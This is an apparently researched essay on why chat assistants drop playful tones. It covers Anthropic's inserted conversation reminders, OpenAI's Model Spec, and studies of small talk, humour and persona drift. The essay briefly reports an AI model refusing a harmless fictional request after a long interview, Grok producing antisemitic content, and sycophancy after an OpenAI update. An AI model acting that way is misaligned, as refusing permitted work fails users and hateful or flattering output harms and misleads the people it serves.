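In 2025 Claude users reported that Anthropic was inserting a reminder into long conversations. Anthropic's current prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 confirm the practice. Both list a "long_conversation_reminder" among the reminders still in use, which Anthropic appends to the user's message to help Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations". Under both prompts, Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Neither prompt includes the reminder's text, so they don't show what it told Claude about jokes or role-play in 2025, or whether the wording has changed since.

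The reminder's stated purpose is to counter fading instructions, but in the middle of a game it could have the same effect as the fading. It repeats Anthropic's instructions, while nothing repeats the premise that Gerald is running for mayor. If the reminder mentions staying measured or checking on the user's wellbeing, that text appears right beside the latest joke, where the model is likely to give it weight. The added instruction would then make the model drop its playful manner in a single turn.

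Anthropic also sends warnings when a classifier, a program that sorts messages by type, detects something concerning. These currently include an "ethics_reminder" and an "ip_reminder", which is presumably about intellectual property. If Gerald's owner wanted campaign posters showing the fern beside a famous cartoon hedgehog, the model might become guarded for legal reasons that have little to do with harm. Willison suspects that Anthropic added its strict rules on song lyrics to the Fable 5.1 prompt because music publishers were suing the company.

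The model can also change, because Anthropic can redirect a query from one of the Fable 5 models to Opus 5 when safeguards flag it. The Opus 5 prompt quotes Anthropic's statement that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger, on average, in under 5% of sessions. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, so a subplot in which the ficus hacks Gerald's email could conceivably trigger them. The user would then be joking with a different model, whose prompt, unlike Fable 5's, doesn't rule out formatting in friendly chats.

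A very long ChatGPT conversation can exceed what the model can process. OpenAI then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. If this removed the opening of the game, the model would receive a message about a ficus in a waiting room without the context that explains it.

### What a user can adjust

The Model Spec's levels of authority determine what ChatGPT's preset styles can change. Guidelines are the lowest level, and a user can override them without saying so, just by writing casually. User-level rules rank above guidelines, and a user can override them only with an explicit instruction. The higher levels are for developer rules, rules for OpenAI's own system messages and rules that nobody can override. OpenAI promises that customisation in its consumer products will never override anything above the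 guideline level.

The rules on warmth, humour and professional tone are guidelines, so a preset can make ChatGPT drier or jokier. Most of the rules about taking part in a conversation are at the user level, including those on responding with what the moment calls for, asking relevant questions and showing interest. The rule against pretending to have feelings is also at the user level. The "Don't be sycophantic" rule was at that level in the February 2025 version, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

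Presets are meant mostly to change the model's tone, not how it engages with the user, so changing the preset may not help a user who finds the model unresponsive. If a preset produced the jolly reply about the ficus, which had three exclamation marks and gave the user nothing to respond to, it would not be working as OpenAI intended.

Typing an instruction is more powerful than choosing a preset. A user who explicitly asks for a gloomy robot that complains about its circuits can override the rule about feelings. Claude's apps also have a field for personal preferences and a feature for writing style. But asking for wit in advance is a clumsy way to get it, and part of what users miss is an assistant that notices a joke without being told to.

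### Reasons for restraint

Honesty is one reason to hold back. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. If the assistant replies that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, OpenAI counts that as a violation because the model is pretending to have feelings. The compliant reply says that it is "chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user. That isn't quite literally true of a language model either, but nobody would take it as a report of an inner life, whereas some users might believe the cosmic-ray reply and think the model was unhappy. The cosmic-ray reply also has other problems, since it answers a sad person by claiming to be sad too and then asks "How can I help?"

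Companies also worry about emotional dependence and about flattery, especially since OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI wants its models to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend by default, and to ask questions because the answers matter, "not merely to keep the conversation going". Anthropic tells Claude not to ask departing users to stay. Earlier rules also told Claude not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk, but Anthropic dropped these between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to a summary written by GPT-5.6 Luna and published by Willison.

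Developers also face the problem of serving everyone with one default tone. OpenAI asks for replies that a user could show to "a coworker, teacher, doctor, or the like". It concedes that its defaults won't suit everyone, but argues that writing them down makes the model more predictable than letting it work out the right manner each time. Users' ages complicate this, and in December 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

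Grok's failure in July may also make developers hesitant to tell a model to loosen up. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic content on a prompt that included "You tell it like it is", an instruction that looks like it is only about tone.

These are good reasons to avoid certain kinds of liveliness. Most of them concern what the model claims to feel, what it says about the user or how close it pretends to be, so they apply much less to a fern's campaign for mayor. The question about the property developer involves none of those things.

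OpenAI also treats too much restraint as a fault. In one of its examples, a user announces, with several extra letters, that they are going to be a lawyer. OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply that law school is a lot of work and ask whether they feel ready. It also marks as a violation a correct but transactional answer to a question about small yellow birds. OpenAI evidently thinks a flat reply fails the user even when it is accurate and harmless.

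The argument for one default is harder to answer, since users complain about warmth as well as coldness. But Gerald's owner had been joking for two turns before the model changed its manner, so the model didn't need a default. It should have continued in the same tone, both under the Model Spec's rule on casual tone and as a matter of ordinary good sense.

### Gerald's third turn under two documents

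In the houseplant dialogue, the user reveals that Gerald's opponent is the ficus in the dentist's waiting room. Under the Model Spec, her joking has already overridden the professional default. She also made the model campaign manager. OpenAI wants the model to assume that earlier context still applies when it isn't clear whether a user has changed the subject, so it should stay in that role. OpenAI allows untrue statements in role-play, so the model can go along with the absurd election. Its reply should be short because her message is chatty. OpenAI's rule on creativity also discourages "shallow or generic statements", and advice to know your audience fits that description.

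A suitable reply would be something like "Most people who know the ficus met it just before a filling. I want that in our first advert. Is Gerald free on Thursday?" The jolly reply would probably fail for being hyperbolic. The deadpan reply is harder to judge because OpenAI marks dry answers as violations in some examples, but those answers were not jokes.

The Opus 5 prompt leads to nearly the same result for different reasons. The message gives Claude no reason to refuse. Claude should respond to the information provided, be brief and ask no more than one question, and the suggested reply does all that. The deadpan reply fits better because it is plain and direct. The pun on "un-be-leaf-able" would conflict with the preference against clever phrasing.

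The documents differ most clearly on invention. Of the four points on the engagement scale, Anthropic most clearly encourages Claude to respond to what the user has just written and leave them something to answer. It allows Claude to add to the premise but doesn't ask it to. OpenAI does ask, at least in general terms, for "delightful surprise" and some risk-taking. A model could follow every line of the Opus 5 prompt and still be a polite, attentive and slightly passive partner, unless it had been trained to contribute.

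Neither document calls for the speech tips, though a literal reader could find some support for them in both. OpenAI wants concrete suggestions when a user asks for advice, and doesn't want creativity to make answers less useful. Tips would count as useful if the model decided that the user really wanted a good speech. Under the Opus 5 prompt, tips on several topics might count as complicated enough for a list. Both readings depend on missing the joke or assuming there is a practical request behind it. If a model does that often, the problem is probably how it weighs helpfulness against play, and rewriting the passage on humour might not fix it.

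### From the document to the behaviour

Sometimes a model follows its prompt almost too closely. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers an original character, a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed the same request into Claude and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. The reply ended with an offer to add the boy's name or age or change the colours, which wasn't in the example and must have come from somewhere else. Willison's test was a single attempt, but the playful part of the reply apparently came straight from the prompt.

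In other cases the model doesn't follow the developer's guidance. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The document shows that OpenAI wanted wit, but finding out whether users got it requires reading conversations. These failures can also go unnoticed, because a dull reply to a joke causes no incident for the company to investigate.

By October 2025, OpenAI had asked its models to be playful. Seven months later, a user on its forum still called GPT-5.5 Instant corporate and robotic. Part of that could be intended, since the document that asked for playfulness also set a colleague-like default. But OpenAI had also told its models not to be transactional, deflect compliments or answer good news with a warning about hard work. When a model does those things anyway, its designers' intentions can't be the only cause.

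## Studies of people in casual conversation with chat models

*More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) scored small talk by people and by ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2 on the same scales. These models are several generations old, so the scores may not describe current assistants. The study is still the clearest measurement of the gap between sounding friendly and taking part in the conversation, because it has separate scores for each.

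### Small talk, line by line

Three volunteers held 150 conversations over 15 days in a window that didn't show which model was answering. Each model's system prompt included the instruction to be "a friendly companion who engages in casual, small talk conversation". Two research assistants then rated 1,547 lines from both the volunteers and the models, without knowing who had written them. They scored each line from 1 to 5 for tone, length, detail and coherence. They also rated how much each line gave information, offered help, expressed feelings or opinions, or invited the other speaker to say more. The researchers converted these four ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

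| What the raters scored | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tone (1 = very negative, 5 = very positive) | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| Wordiness (1–5) | 4.55 | 1.23 |
| Specific detail (1–5) | 4.54 | 1.66 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 1.88 | 4.56 |
| Informative (0–1) | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Assistive (0–1) | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Expressive (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Directed at the other person (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The models sounded almost exactly as pleasant as the people did, so measuring only tone would have missed the differences between them. The models wrote much longer lines and kept offering help, which the volunteers almost never did. The models also expressed less and did less to draw the other person out.

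Tone has a narrower meaning here than in the scores for Gerald's campaign manager. The raters judged only how positive a line sounded, so a deadpan joke and a weather report could both get a 3. The table therefore can't show whether the models were as playful as the volunteers.

The gap also widened as the conversations went on. With each response, the models became about a tenth of a point wordier and a tenth of a point less coherent. They also became more informative, slightly more assistive and less attentive to the other person, but their tone didn't change. Ramnauth and colleagues ran this analysis to see whether the prompt's influence faded over time, and the results fit that explanation. The volunteers may also have contributed, because ten lines into a chat, people have usually moved from small talk to something a model can give advice about.

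One model ended a message by offering to answer any more questions and wishing the volunteer a fantastic weekend and an enjoyable hike. The volunteer commented that they couldn't see how to continue without forcing it. The message was warm, but it read like a shop assistant ending a sale. In another chat, the model asked several questions about learning the piano in a single message, and the volunteer found the conversation hard to follow. Giving the user something to answer evidently helps only in moderation. Another volunteer felt "reprimanded" for expressing an opinion after receiving an informative reply about iPhones.

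The large number of lines makes the averages precise for these conversations, but every human line came from only three volunteers, who may simply have been terse typists. The researchers also define small talk as brief and unspecific, so a long, detailed reply counts against a model even if the reader enjoyed it. The raters agreed well with each other, but they could probably tell that a paragraph ending with an offer of help came from a model. The models' very low coherence score is surprising for such fluent systems, and may come from replies that covered several topics at once. A running joke might also have gone better than small talk, because it gives a model more to build on.

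Ramnauth and colleagues then tried to fix the problem without retraining the model. They had a second copy of GPT-3.5 check each reply for length, sentiment, detail, coherence and words such as "help" and "assist". If a reply failed a check, the second copy either sent the first advice for later replies or made it try again. It gave advice on 106 of 250 replies and required a new attempt for 14. With this supervision, the model wrote shorter, more positive and more coherent replies than it had alone.

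The researchers also put both versions into Jibo, a small tabletop robot, and had 25 people chat with each. Twenty-one disliked what the unsupervised version said, and one compared it to talking to a wall. Twenty-three described the supervised version with words such as "relevant" or "natural". Another 100 people watched videos of five of these participants and rated the supervised robot 1.84 points higher out of ten for casual chat and 1.01 points higher for responsiveness.

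This is good evidence against limited skill, at least for small talk, because the same model did much better with different instructions. It is weaker evidence about fading, because the observer's messages included criticism that was not in the original prompt, such as that a reply was too negative. These messages may have helped by reminding the model of the task or by explaining it properly for the first time. Repeating the original prompt word for word would have helped to separate these two explanations.

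### Copying the user's words

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's wording, which linguists call convergence. If chat models were stuck in their own register, they should do little of this. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The formula is a subtraction:

convergence = P(reply has a feature, given that the user's message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

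Suppose a user and a model exchange 100 pairs of messages, and 20 of the user's messages contain the word "plant". The model uses the word in 15 replies, 12 of them to those 20 messages. The first probability is 12/20, or 0.60, and the second is 15/100, or 0.15, so the convergence is 0.45. A score of zero would mean the model was equally likely to use the word whether or not the user had just used it. A negative score would mean the model tended to avoid the word after the user used it.

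Blevins applied the formula to function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, and to 100 common nouns. In English, ChatGPT copied its users' function words about twice as much as they copied ChatGPT's (scores of 0.068 and 0.035), and their nouns about three times as much (0.442 and 0.141). The imbalance held in all eight languages tested. It was especially large for negative words such as "not" (0.213 and 0.081).

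In two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogue and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, speakers scored between 0.020 and 0.036 for function words and between 0.103 and 0.132 for nouns, similar to the ChatGPT users' scores. By this measure, people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapts far more than people do.

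A model can copy a person's words without joining her game, so this doesn't necessarily contradict complaints that models won't play along. When Gerald's owner mentions the ficus in the dentist's waiting room, a model could reply, "A ficus in a dentist's waiting room usually needs bright, indirect light." The formula counts this as copying because it repeats nearly every noun she used, even though it abandons the election. The reply "Then we attack its record on flossing" continues the campaign but doesn't count as copying, because it repeats none of those nouns.

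High noun scores also come partly from staying on topic. Someone who asks about Python will get a reply containing "Python", but can then write "make it shorter" without repeating the word. The difference between asking and answering can't be the whole explanation, because people asking for help in the Ubuntu chats scored almost the same as the people giving it. Message length may matter more. By Blevins's counts, a pair of messages averages more than 400 tokens in the English WildChat sample and about 40 in the Ubuntu chats, so ChatGPT had far more room to repeat the user's nouns.

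Convergence did not generally fade. Of the 32 trends Blevins fitted across languages, speakers and types of word, only ten were statistically significant, and these went in both directions. The informative part of a model's replies could therefore grow, as it did in the small-talk study, while the model kept echoing the user's vocabulary at a constant rate. However, the conversations are short, with at most ten pairs of messages, and come only from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Blevins also doesn't separate the effects of post-training, although other experiments have found that tuned models converge less than base models.

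### How much use is playful

Conversations like Gerald's make up a tiny share of chat model use. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI found that three in four ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 11% of use as "expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives narrower figures of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role play. Even that 0.4% includes people who treat the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

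Still, 0.4% of 2.5 billion daily messages is ten million. That is probably an undercount of play, because OpenAI uses a language model to assign each sampled message to a single topic, and its list puts fiction under writing and creative ideas under practical guidance. If Gerald's owner asked for a campaign speech, her message could count as writing. Messages from someone who jokes while getting help with a spreadsheet would probably count as technical help.

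Newer data don't give a clearer answer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but the data dictionary for the first release groups games and role play with greetings, chit-chat and personal reflection under "self-expression", so a rise in that category's share could come from more joking or more personal reflection. Anthropic's usage reports are mainly about work. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that people use Claude for a wider variety of things than before, with slightly lower-wage tasks on average. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds hourly usage patterns and a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. These measures suit questions about the economy better than questions about playful conversation.

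These shares may explain why assistants sound flat by default. If a company chose the conversations for preference training in proportion to use, about one in 250 would involve a game or role play. The judges would spend nearly all their time rewarding clear, informative answers, and the model would learn habits that suit those answers, even if nobody disliked jokes. Companies don't publish the mix of conversations they train on, so this is a guess about their priorities based on how customers use the assistants.

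How much people use a chat model is also a poor guide to how much they care about it. GPT-4o had few daily users left when OpenAI retired it, yet the protest was considerable. Personal use is also growing. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* reports that non-work messages grew eightfold in the year from June 2024, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. Most of the growth came from people using ChatGPT for personal matters more often the longer they had it. Many of those messages are about things like recipes, but a stiff manner is more noticeable even there than in help with a spreadsheet.

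### One model with two sets of instructions

If lack of skill causes the flatness, changing the instructions shouldn't help much. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested something close to this in a study first released in 2025. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published version. A judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, on a split screen, then decided which was the person. The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, and gave others a character to play as well.

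GPT-4.5 beat the real person 73% of the time with the character and 36% of the time without it. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the rates were 56% and 38%. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the counts for GPT-4.5, which show the effect in both groups of participants.

| Judges | GPT-4.5 with a persona | GPT-4.5 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) |
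| University students | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 18 of 65 (27.7%) |

The character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and video games, didn't know much about the world and didn't try very hard to seem human. This persona is nearly the opposite of a helpful assistant. Judges tended to pick as human whoever made typos, lacked knowledge or answered directly without sounding formal. In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of the time, so the effect didn't depend on the chats being brief.

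According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what seeming human requires. This could also explain the list of speech tips. A model may be able to play along with a fern's campaign but fail to notice that nobody wants practical advice. If so, it has trouble recognising what kind of reply the conversation calls for, and an instruction can tell it in advance.

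A model can pass as human without being good company. The persona prompt may have helped GPT-4.5 pass partly by making it less forthcoming, and an introvert who barely tries might not play along with a joke. The version without a persona wasn't an ordinary assistant, because its prompt also told it that it was taking a Turing test.

In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 32 people watch two stand-up sets by the same AI system. For one set, the researchers prompted it only for a talk-show transcript with jokes, and it produced familiar material, such as going to a shop for milk and coming home with 37 other items. For the other, they prompted it to joke about being a machine, and it introduced itself as "standup.exe" and described sleep as "defrag and reboot".

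The audience found the machine comedian warmer and more lifelike than the generic one, and rated it higher for humour (4.89 against 3.72). Viewers called the generic act's jokes old and its delivery flat, and one said it seemed to be reading from a script. But they tired of the machine comedian when it kept complaining about how humans treated it.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to machine identity, but the two prompts differed in other ways. After interviewing people with comedy experience and analysing 50 stand-up videos, they also told the machine comedian to use irony and exaggeration, build each joke in three stages and pause after the punchline. The same advice without the machine identity might have worked just as well. The result still shows that a short, vague request for jokes doesn't reveal how funny a model can be. It shows less about shared games, because the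 audience could respond only by pressing a "haha" or an applause button.

### Making jokes and choosing them

Even with good instructions, models are not especially funny. Sakabe and colleagues gave 200 Oogiri topics to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and had Japanese speakers rate the answers from 0 to 4. The raters also scored human answers from two competition websites. Popular human answers averaged 2.56 for funniness, middling ones 1.91 and unpopular ones 1.23. Gemini averaged 1.80, GPT-4.1 1.62 and Claude 1.50.

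That is better than it may sound, since people who enter joke competitions are presumably funnier than most. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.98 when the researchers asked it for serious answers, so its funniness depended a good deal on what they asked for. An assistant with this much ability could joke well enough to keep Gerald's campaign going.

Sakabe and colleagues also report that the models lack empathy, meaning that people find their answers hard to relate to. Gemini's answers scored 2.05 for empathy, well below the most popular human answers (2.62) but close to middling ones (2.10). When people judged how funny answers were, their ratings depended most on empathy, while the models' ratings depended most on novelty. The ficus is a good opponent partly because many people have sat beside one in a dentist's waiting room. A model that favors novelty might choose a less familiar opponent, such as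 one from outer space.

Models seem to rate original jokes higher, at least when they are told they are rating jokes, which is some evidence against the idea that automated judges favour familiar text. They might still rate a conventional reply higher if they were not told that the conversation was a joke.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested models' taste in humor more directly with Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly 5,000 rounds that people had already played online, with ten cards to choose from in each round.

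The models chose the same card as the human player only 13% to 18% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched 10% of the time, and always choosing the most popular card 19%. These low scores don't prove that the models have a poor sense of humour, because two people playing the same hand might not agree often either. The researchers couldn't check this with their data, but even a program trained on human players' choices matched them only 20% of the time.

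The models agreed with one another more often, between 21% and 45% of the time depending on the pair. They seem to share some tastes that people don't. They also favoured certain card positions for reasons unrelated to the joke, with DeepSeek favouring the third card and Grok the last. Fettach and colleagues could predict more than a third of Grok's choices from the cards' topics and positions, without using the sentence the card was meant to complete. A model that chooses this way may recognise the sort of thing people laugh at without working out why it is funny in that sentence.

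All five models picked fewer cards about politics or identity than people did, which fits the idea that they avoid sensitive subjects. But four of the five picked more cards about sex and bodily functions than people did. Only GPT-5.2 picked fewer cards about sex (15% of its choices, compared with 24% of people's). Caution about harm seems to depend on the subject and on the company that made the model, so it is unlikely to explain why an assistant would abandon a playful premise such as a mayoral race between houseplants.

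In conversation, a joke also has to suit the person. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 50 invented users, each with a detailed personality and sense of humour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the users through ten sessions of five turns and scored every reply on up to seven measures. Averaged over five models, fitting the user's sense of humour scored lowest, at 3.40 out of 5, just below matching the user's formality, at 3.42. Adjusting to the user's knowledge scored highest, at 3.84.

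Humour was not the lowest score for any single model, so the ranking is less damning than it looks. GPT-5 scored 3.79 for humour, and its lowest score was for judging how long its replies should be. Qwen3 scored 2.64 for humour, which pulled the average down. The researchers attribute GPT-5's lost points to its tendency to warm up and start joking during a session, even with users who disliked jokes.

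Nor were these users people. A language model judged whether other language models were funny, and the card game suggests that models may share tastes. The researchers checked replies for only five of the invented users themselves, and found that the scores matched their own impressions. LikeBench also skips a measure on turns where it doesn't apply, and humour counts only "when humor appears". A model that never attempted a joke might lose fewer points than one that tried and misjudged its audience. (Researchers have also trained models with rewards for humour, but the tests described here used ordinary released models.)

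### The same joke from a person or a machine

Rao and colleagues found no sign that people find a joke less funny because they expect little wit from a machine. Volunteers rated the study's Mandarin puns 1.94 points funnier than control messages without a joke when they believed the sender was a chatbot, and 1.63 points funnier when they believed it was a person. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Who they thought had sent the jokes also didn't affect how well they understood them, although their brain responses differed.

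The small-talk study supports the same conclusion. Its two raters didn't know who had written each line, yet they gave the models' lines very different scores from the volunteers'. Even if the raters sometimes guessed the speaker, the text itself differed, so expectation alone can't explain the gap. Blevins's results also suggest that people don't hold back when they talk to a model, at least in their choice of words. The AI comedian did better when it drew attention to being a machine.

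However, finding a pun funny is easier than keeping up a game. The volunteers in the pun experiment rated single messages, and the comedian's audience pressed buttons. Someone can laugh at a chatbot's joke without wanting to reply, as the writer who enjoyed the quip about Zen reported. An experimenter could test for this by having the same model play Gerald's campaign manager for everyone, telling half the players that a person was typing, and measuring how long each player kept the campaign going.

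Some people may also prefer a machine that sounds like a machine. One of the 100 viewers who compared the two versions of Jibo usually gave the higher rating to the version that stated facts and offered help, explaining that it was "more like the thing it is supposed to be".

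## Tests of whether an assigned style lasts through a long conversation

In the small-talk study, the volunteers themselves may have steered the models towards giving advice. Scripted conversations avoid this problem. Researchers fix the user's messages in advance, send them to the same model with and without a style instruction, and compare the replies turn by turn. Because the user's messages are the same, a consistent difference between the two sets of replies must come from the instruction.

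### The same scripts under three prompts

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested whether an assigned style lasts through a long conversation, using 100 scripts of 100 user messages each. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the scripts, 25 each on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. In April 2026 the researchers ran every script on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once with no added prompt, once with a sarcastic persona and once with a cold one, which produced 90,000 replies. All three models have successors, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

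The sarcastic prompt called for sound advice in an impatient, mocking voice and included the instruction "Try to piss the user off." The cold prompt called for a formal, emotionless machine that always provides a list of actions, which is close to what users complain about. Both prompts included three sample dialogues.

DeepSeek-V3 also acted as judge and rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five measures. Reani and colleagues used harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication to follow the sarcastic persona, and empathic language and human-likeness to follow the cold one. For each measure they calculated a distance from default:

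D = | score with the persona − score without it |

Both scores come from the same model at the same turn of the same script, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Suppose that at turn 10 of a finance script, a model without a persona scores 1 each for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness, while its sarcastic version scores 3, 4 and 5. The differences are 2, 3 and 4, so the average distance is 3. If the sarcastic version scores 1, 2 and 3 at turn 90 and the ordinary version's scores haven't changed, the distance has shrunk to 1.

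| Persona | Model | Distance in turns 1–33 | Distance in late turns | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

The distance between the two versions shrank mostly because the sarcastic ones changed. Over the 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's score for inappropriate communication fell by 3.00 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 2.91. Gemini's fell by only 0.15, so losing a style over a long conversation isn't inevitable.

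The cold persona is more useful for working out how the models' style changes. All three models became warmer, with scores for empathic language rising by 0.82 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.63 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.48 (Gemini). If long conversations simply made models flatter, the cold style should have lasted or grown colder. With both the mocking and the cold personas, replies moved towards what the same model would have written with no persona, and that default was warmer than the cold persona.

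A playful persona should then keep only the traits it shares with the model's default style. A model that is warm and helpful by default, but not inventive, could stay cheerful for a hundred turns after it had stopped adding ideas to the game. The jolly reply about the ficus would fit that description. This is an extrapolation, because neither of the personas tested was playful.

The subject of the conversation also made a difference. The sarcastic persona's distance shrank by 1.02 points in entertainment, 1.61 in mental health, 1.96 in medicine and 2.45 in finance. (A simpler comparison in the same study gives 0.67 for entertainment and 1.55 for the other three combined.) The change was significantly larger in finance than in mental health, although caution about harm would predict the largest change in mental health, where mockery can do the most damage. The cold persona's distance shrank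 most in mental health (1.29) and medicine (0.92), where people tend to want sympathy, and about equally in finance (0.61) and entertainment (0.60). Ranking the subjects by risk therefore doesn't explain both results. Gerald's election is closest to the entertainment scripts, where sarcasm lasted best.

Caution may still explain some of the softening, since the sarcastic prompt asked the models to upset people. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues gave each model an openly harmful persona and one message about mental health, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt. Gemini, the model that had stayed sarcastic, complied every time. Three models are too few to establish a link between caution and softening, and caution can't explain why a harmless cold persona grew warmer.

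Reani and colleagues attribute both changes to how companies align their models. That is plausible, but they didn't test any base models, so they can't separate the effects of post-training from other causes.

### What the scripts leave out

The study measured sarcasm by its unpleasantness, which is its biggest limitation for anyone interested in jokes. Gentle teasing that upset nobody would score close to the default, however funny it was. The results show how long a model will stay rude on request, and wit may fade at a different rate.

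The judge was probably good enough for that purpose. Its scores agreed closely with those of five human raters on four of the measures, but less well on human-likeness (a correlation of about 0.54). The researchers didn't give it the persona prompt, but they did give it three examples with human ratings, selected by persona, subject and stage of the conversation. Those examples could have moved its scores for late replies towards the ratings of other late replies. However, Gemini's sarcasm scores hardly changed under the same procedure, so the judge wasn't simply giving lower scores to everything late in a conversation.

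How the study handled long conversations is a more serious problem. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text to make room for new messages. Their appendix doesn't give the window's size or specify whether the system prompt always stayed inside it. If the prompt stayed, the models had their instructions throughout and lost only their own early replies. Otherwise, they no longer had the instructions by the end, and the study measured how long they continued the style without them. Gemini's stability doesn't show which happened, because a model can continue a style by imitating its own recent replies.

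The scripted users also can't react. By turn 60, a real person would have objected to the mockery, started joking back or left, but the scripted user moves on to the next question. A playful user constantly gives the model new material, as Gerald's owner did with the landscaping firm and the ficus. A joking style might therefore last longer with a willing partner than with a script, or end sooner if the partner stopped laughing.

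### Talking about the character or about shortbread

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that assigned characters faded even when the whole conversation fit in the model's context window. Their longest conversation ran to 110,000 tokens, in a model with room for 262,000, so each model always had the full conversation and the description of its character.

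The researchers tested seven models and eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, the clueless boss Michael Scott and the quick-witted teenager Juno MacGuff. Each character had two kinds of conversation, both 102 rounds long. One was an interview, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other consisted of requests that real users had sent to chat models, such as a recipe for shortbread, a plan for four days in Lyon or a joke. To measure the effect of length, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after every cut.

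A judge model also scored the replies in the conversations themselves for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. All three scores fell in both kinds of conversation, but they fell further when users asked for recipes and travel plans. The models' answers to personality questions moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no character. Words typical of Gaston, such as "Magnificent", also became rarer, and phrases typical of the plain model, such as "As an AI", became more common. By the end, a program that looked for differences between the character's wording and the plain model's found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

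Even in the interviews, answers to questions about the character's background and expertise got worse, at about the same rate as in the task conversations. The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests during the interviews, but not while helping with tasks. Gemma 3 27B, playing a scheming witch called Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused to do so "even for a fictional TV show". Keeping the conversation on the character may therefore preserve the voice but make the model more guarded.

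The fading was an improvement for some users. Models playing a character initially gave worse answers to general requests than the same models without one, and in the interviews that gap closed as the character faded. Someone who wants a shortbread recipe may prefer to get it without the Gaston character. But a user who asks Gerald's campaign manager for help with a real speech in the middle of the joke is introducing the kind of task that made the characters fade.

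### Does the prompt lose its hold, or does the task take over?

The idea that a prompt loses its share of the network's attention goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, by Li and colleagues. In 2024, they had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. They also proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which Leins and colleagues describe as guaranteeing the prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets.

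Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the two kinds of conversation at equal length, and the difference between them remained. The content must therefore matter too, because if only length mattered, a thousand words about shortbread should weaken Gaston as much as a thousand words about him. Loss of attention could still be part of the cause, because the characters also faded in the interviews, and the researchers suggest that accumulating text dilutes the character's description.

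The other likely cause is that practical tasks prompt the model to return to its default style. During post-training, a model learns to answer requests for recipes in a plain, orderly way, and this habit works against the instruction to sound like Gaston. Each plain answer then stays in the conversation as another example for the model to follow. In an interview, each boastful answer gives it an example of Gaston's style instead. This may also be why sarcasm weakened so much in Reani's finance scripts, if they contained more requests for practical advice.

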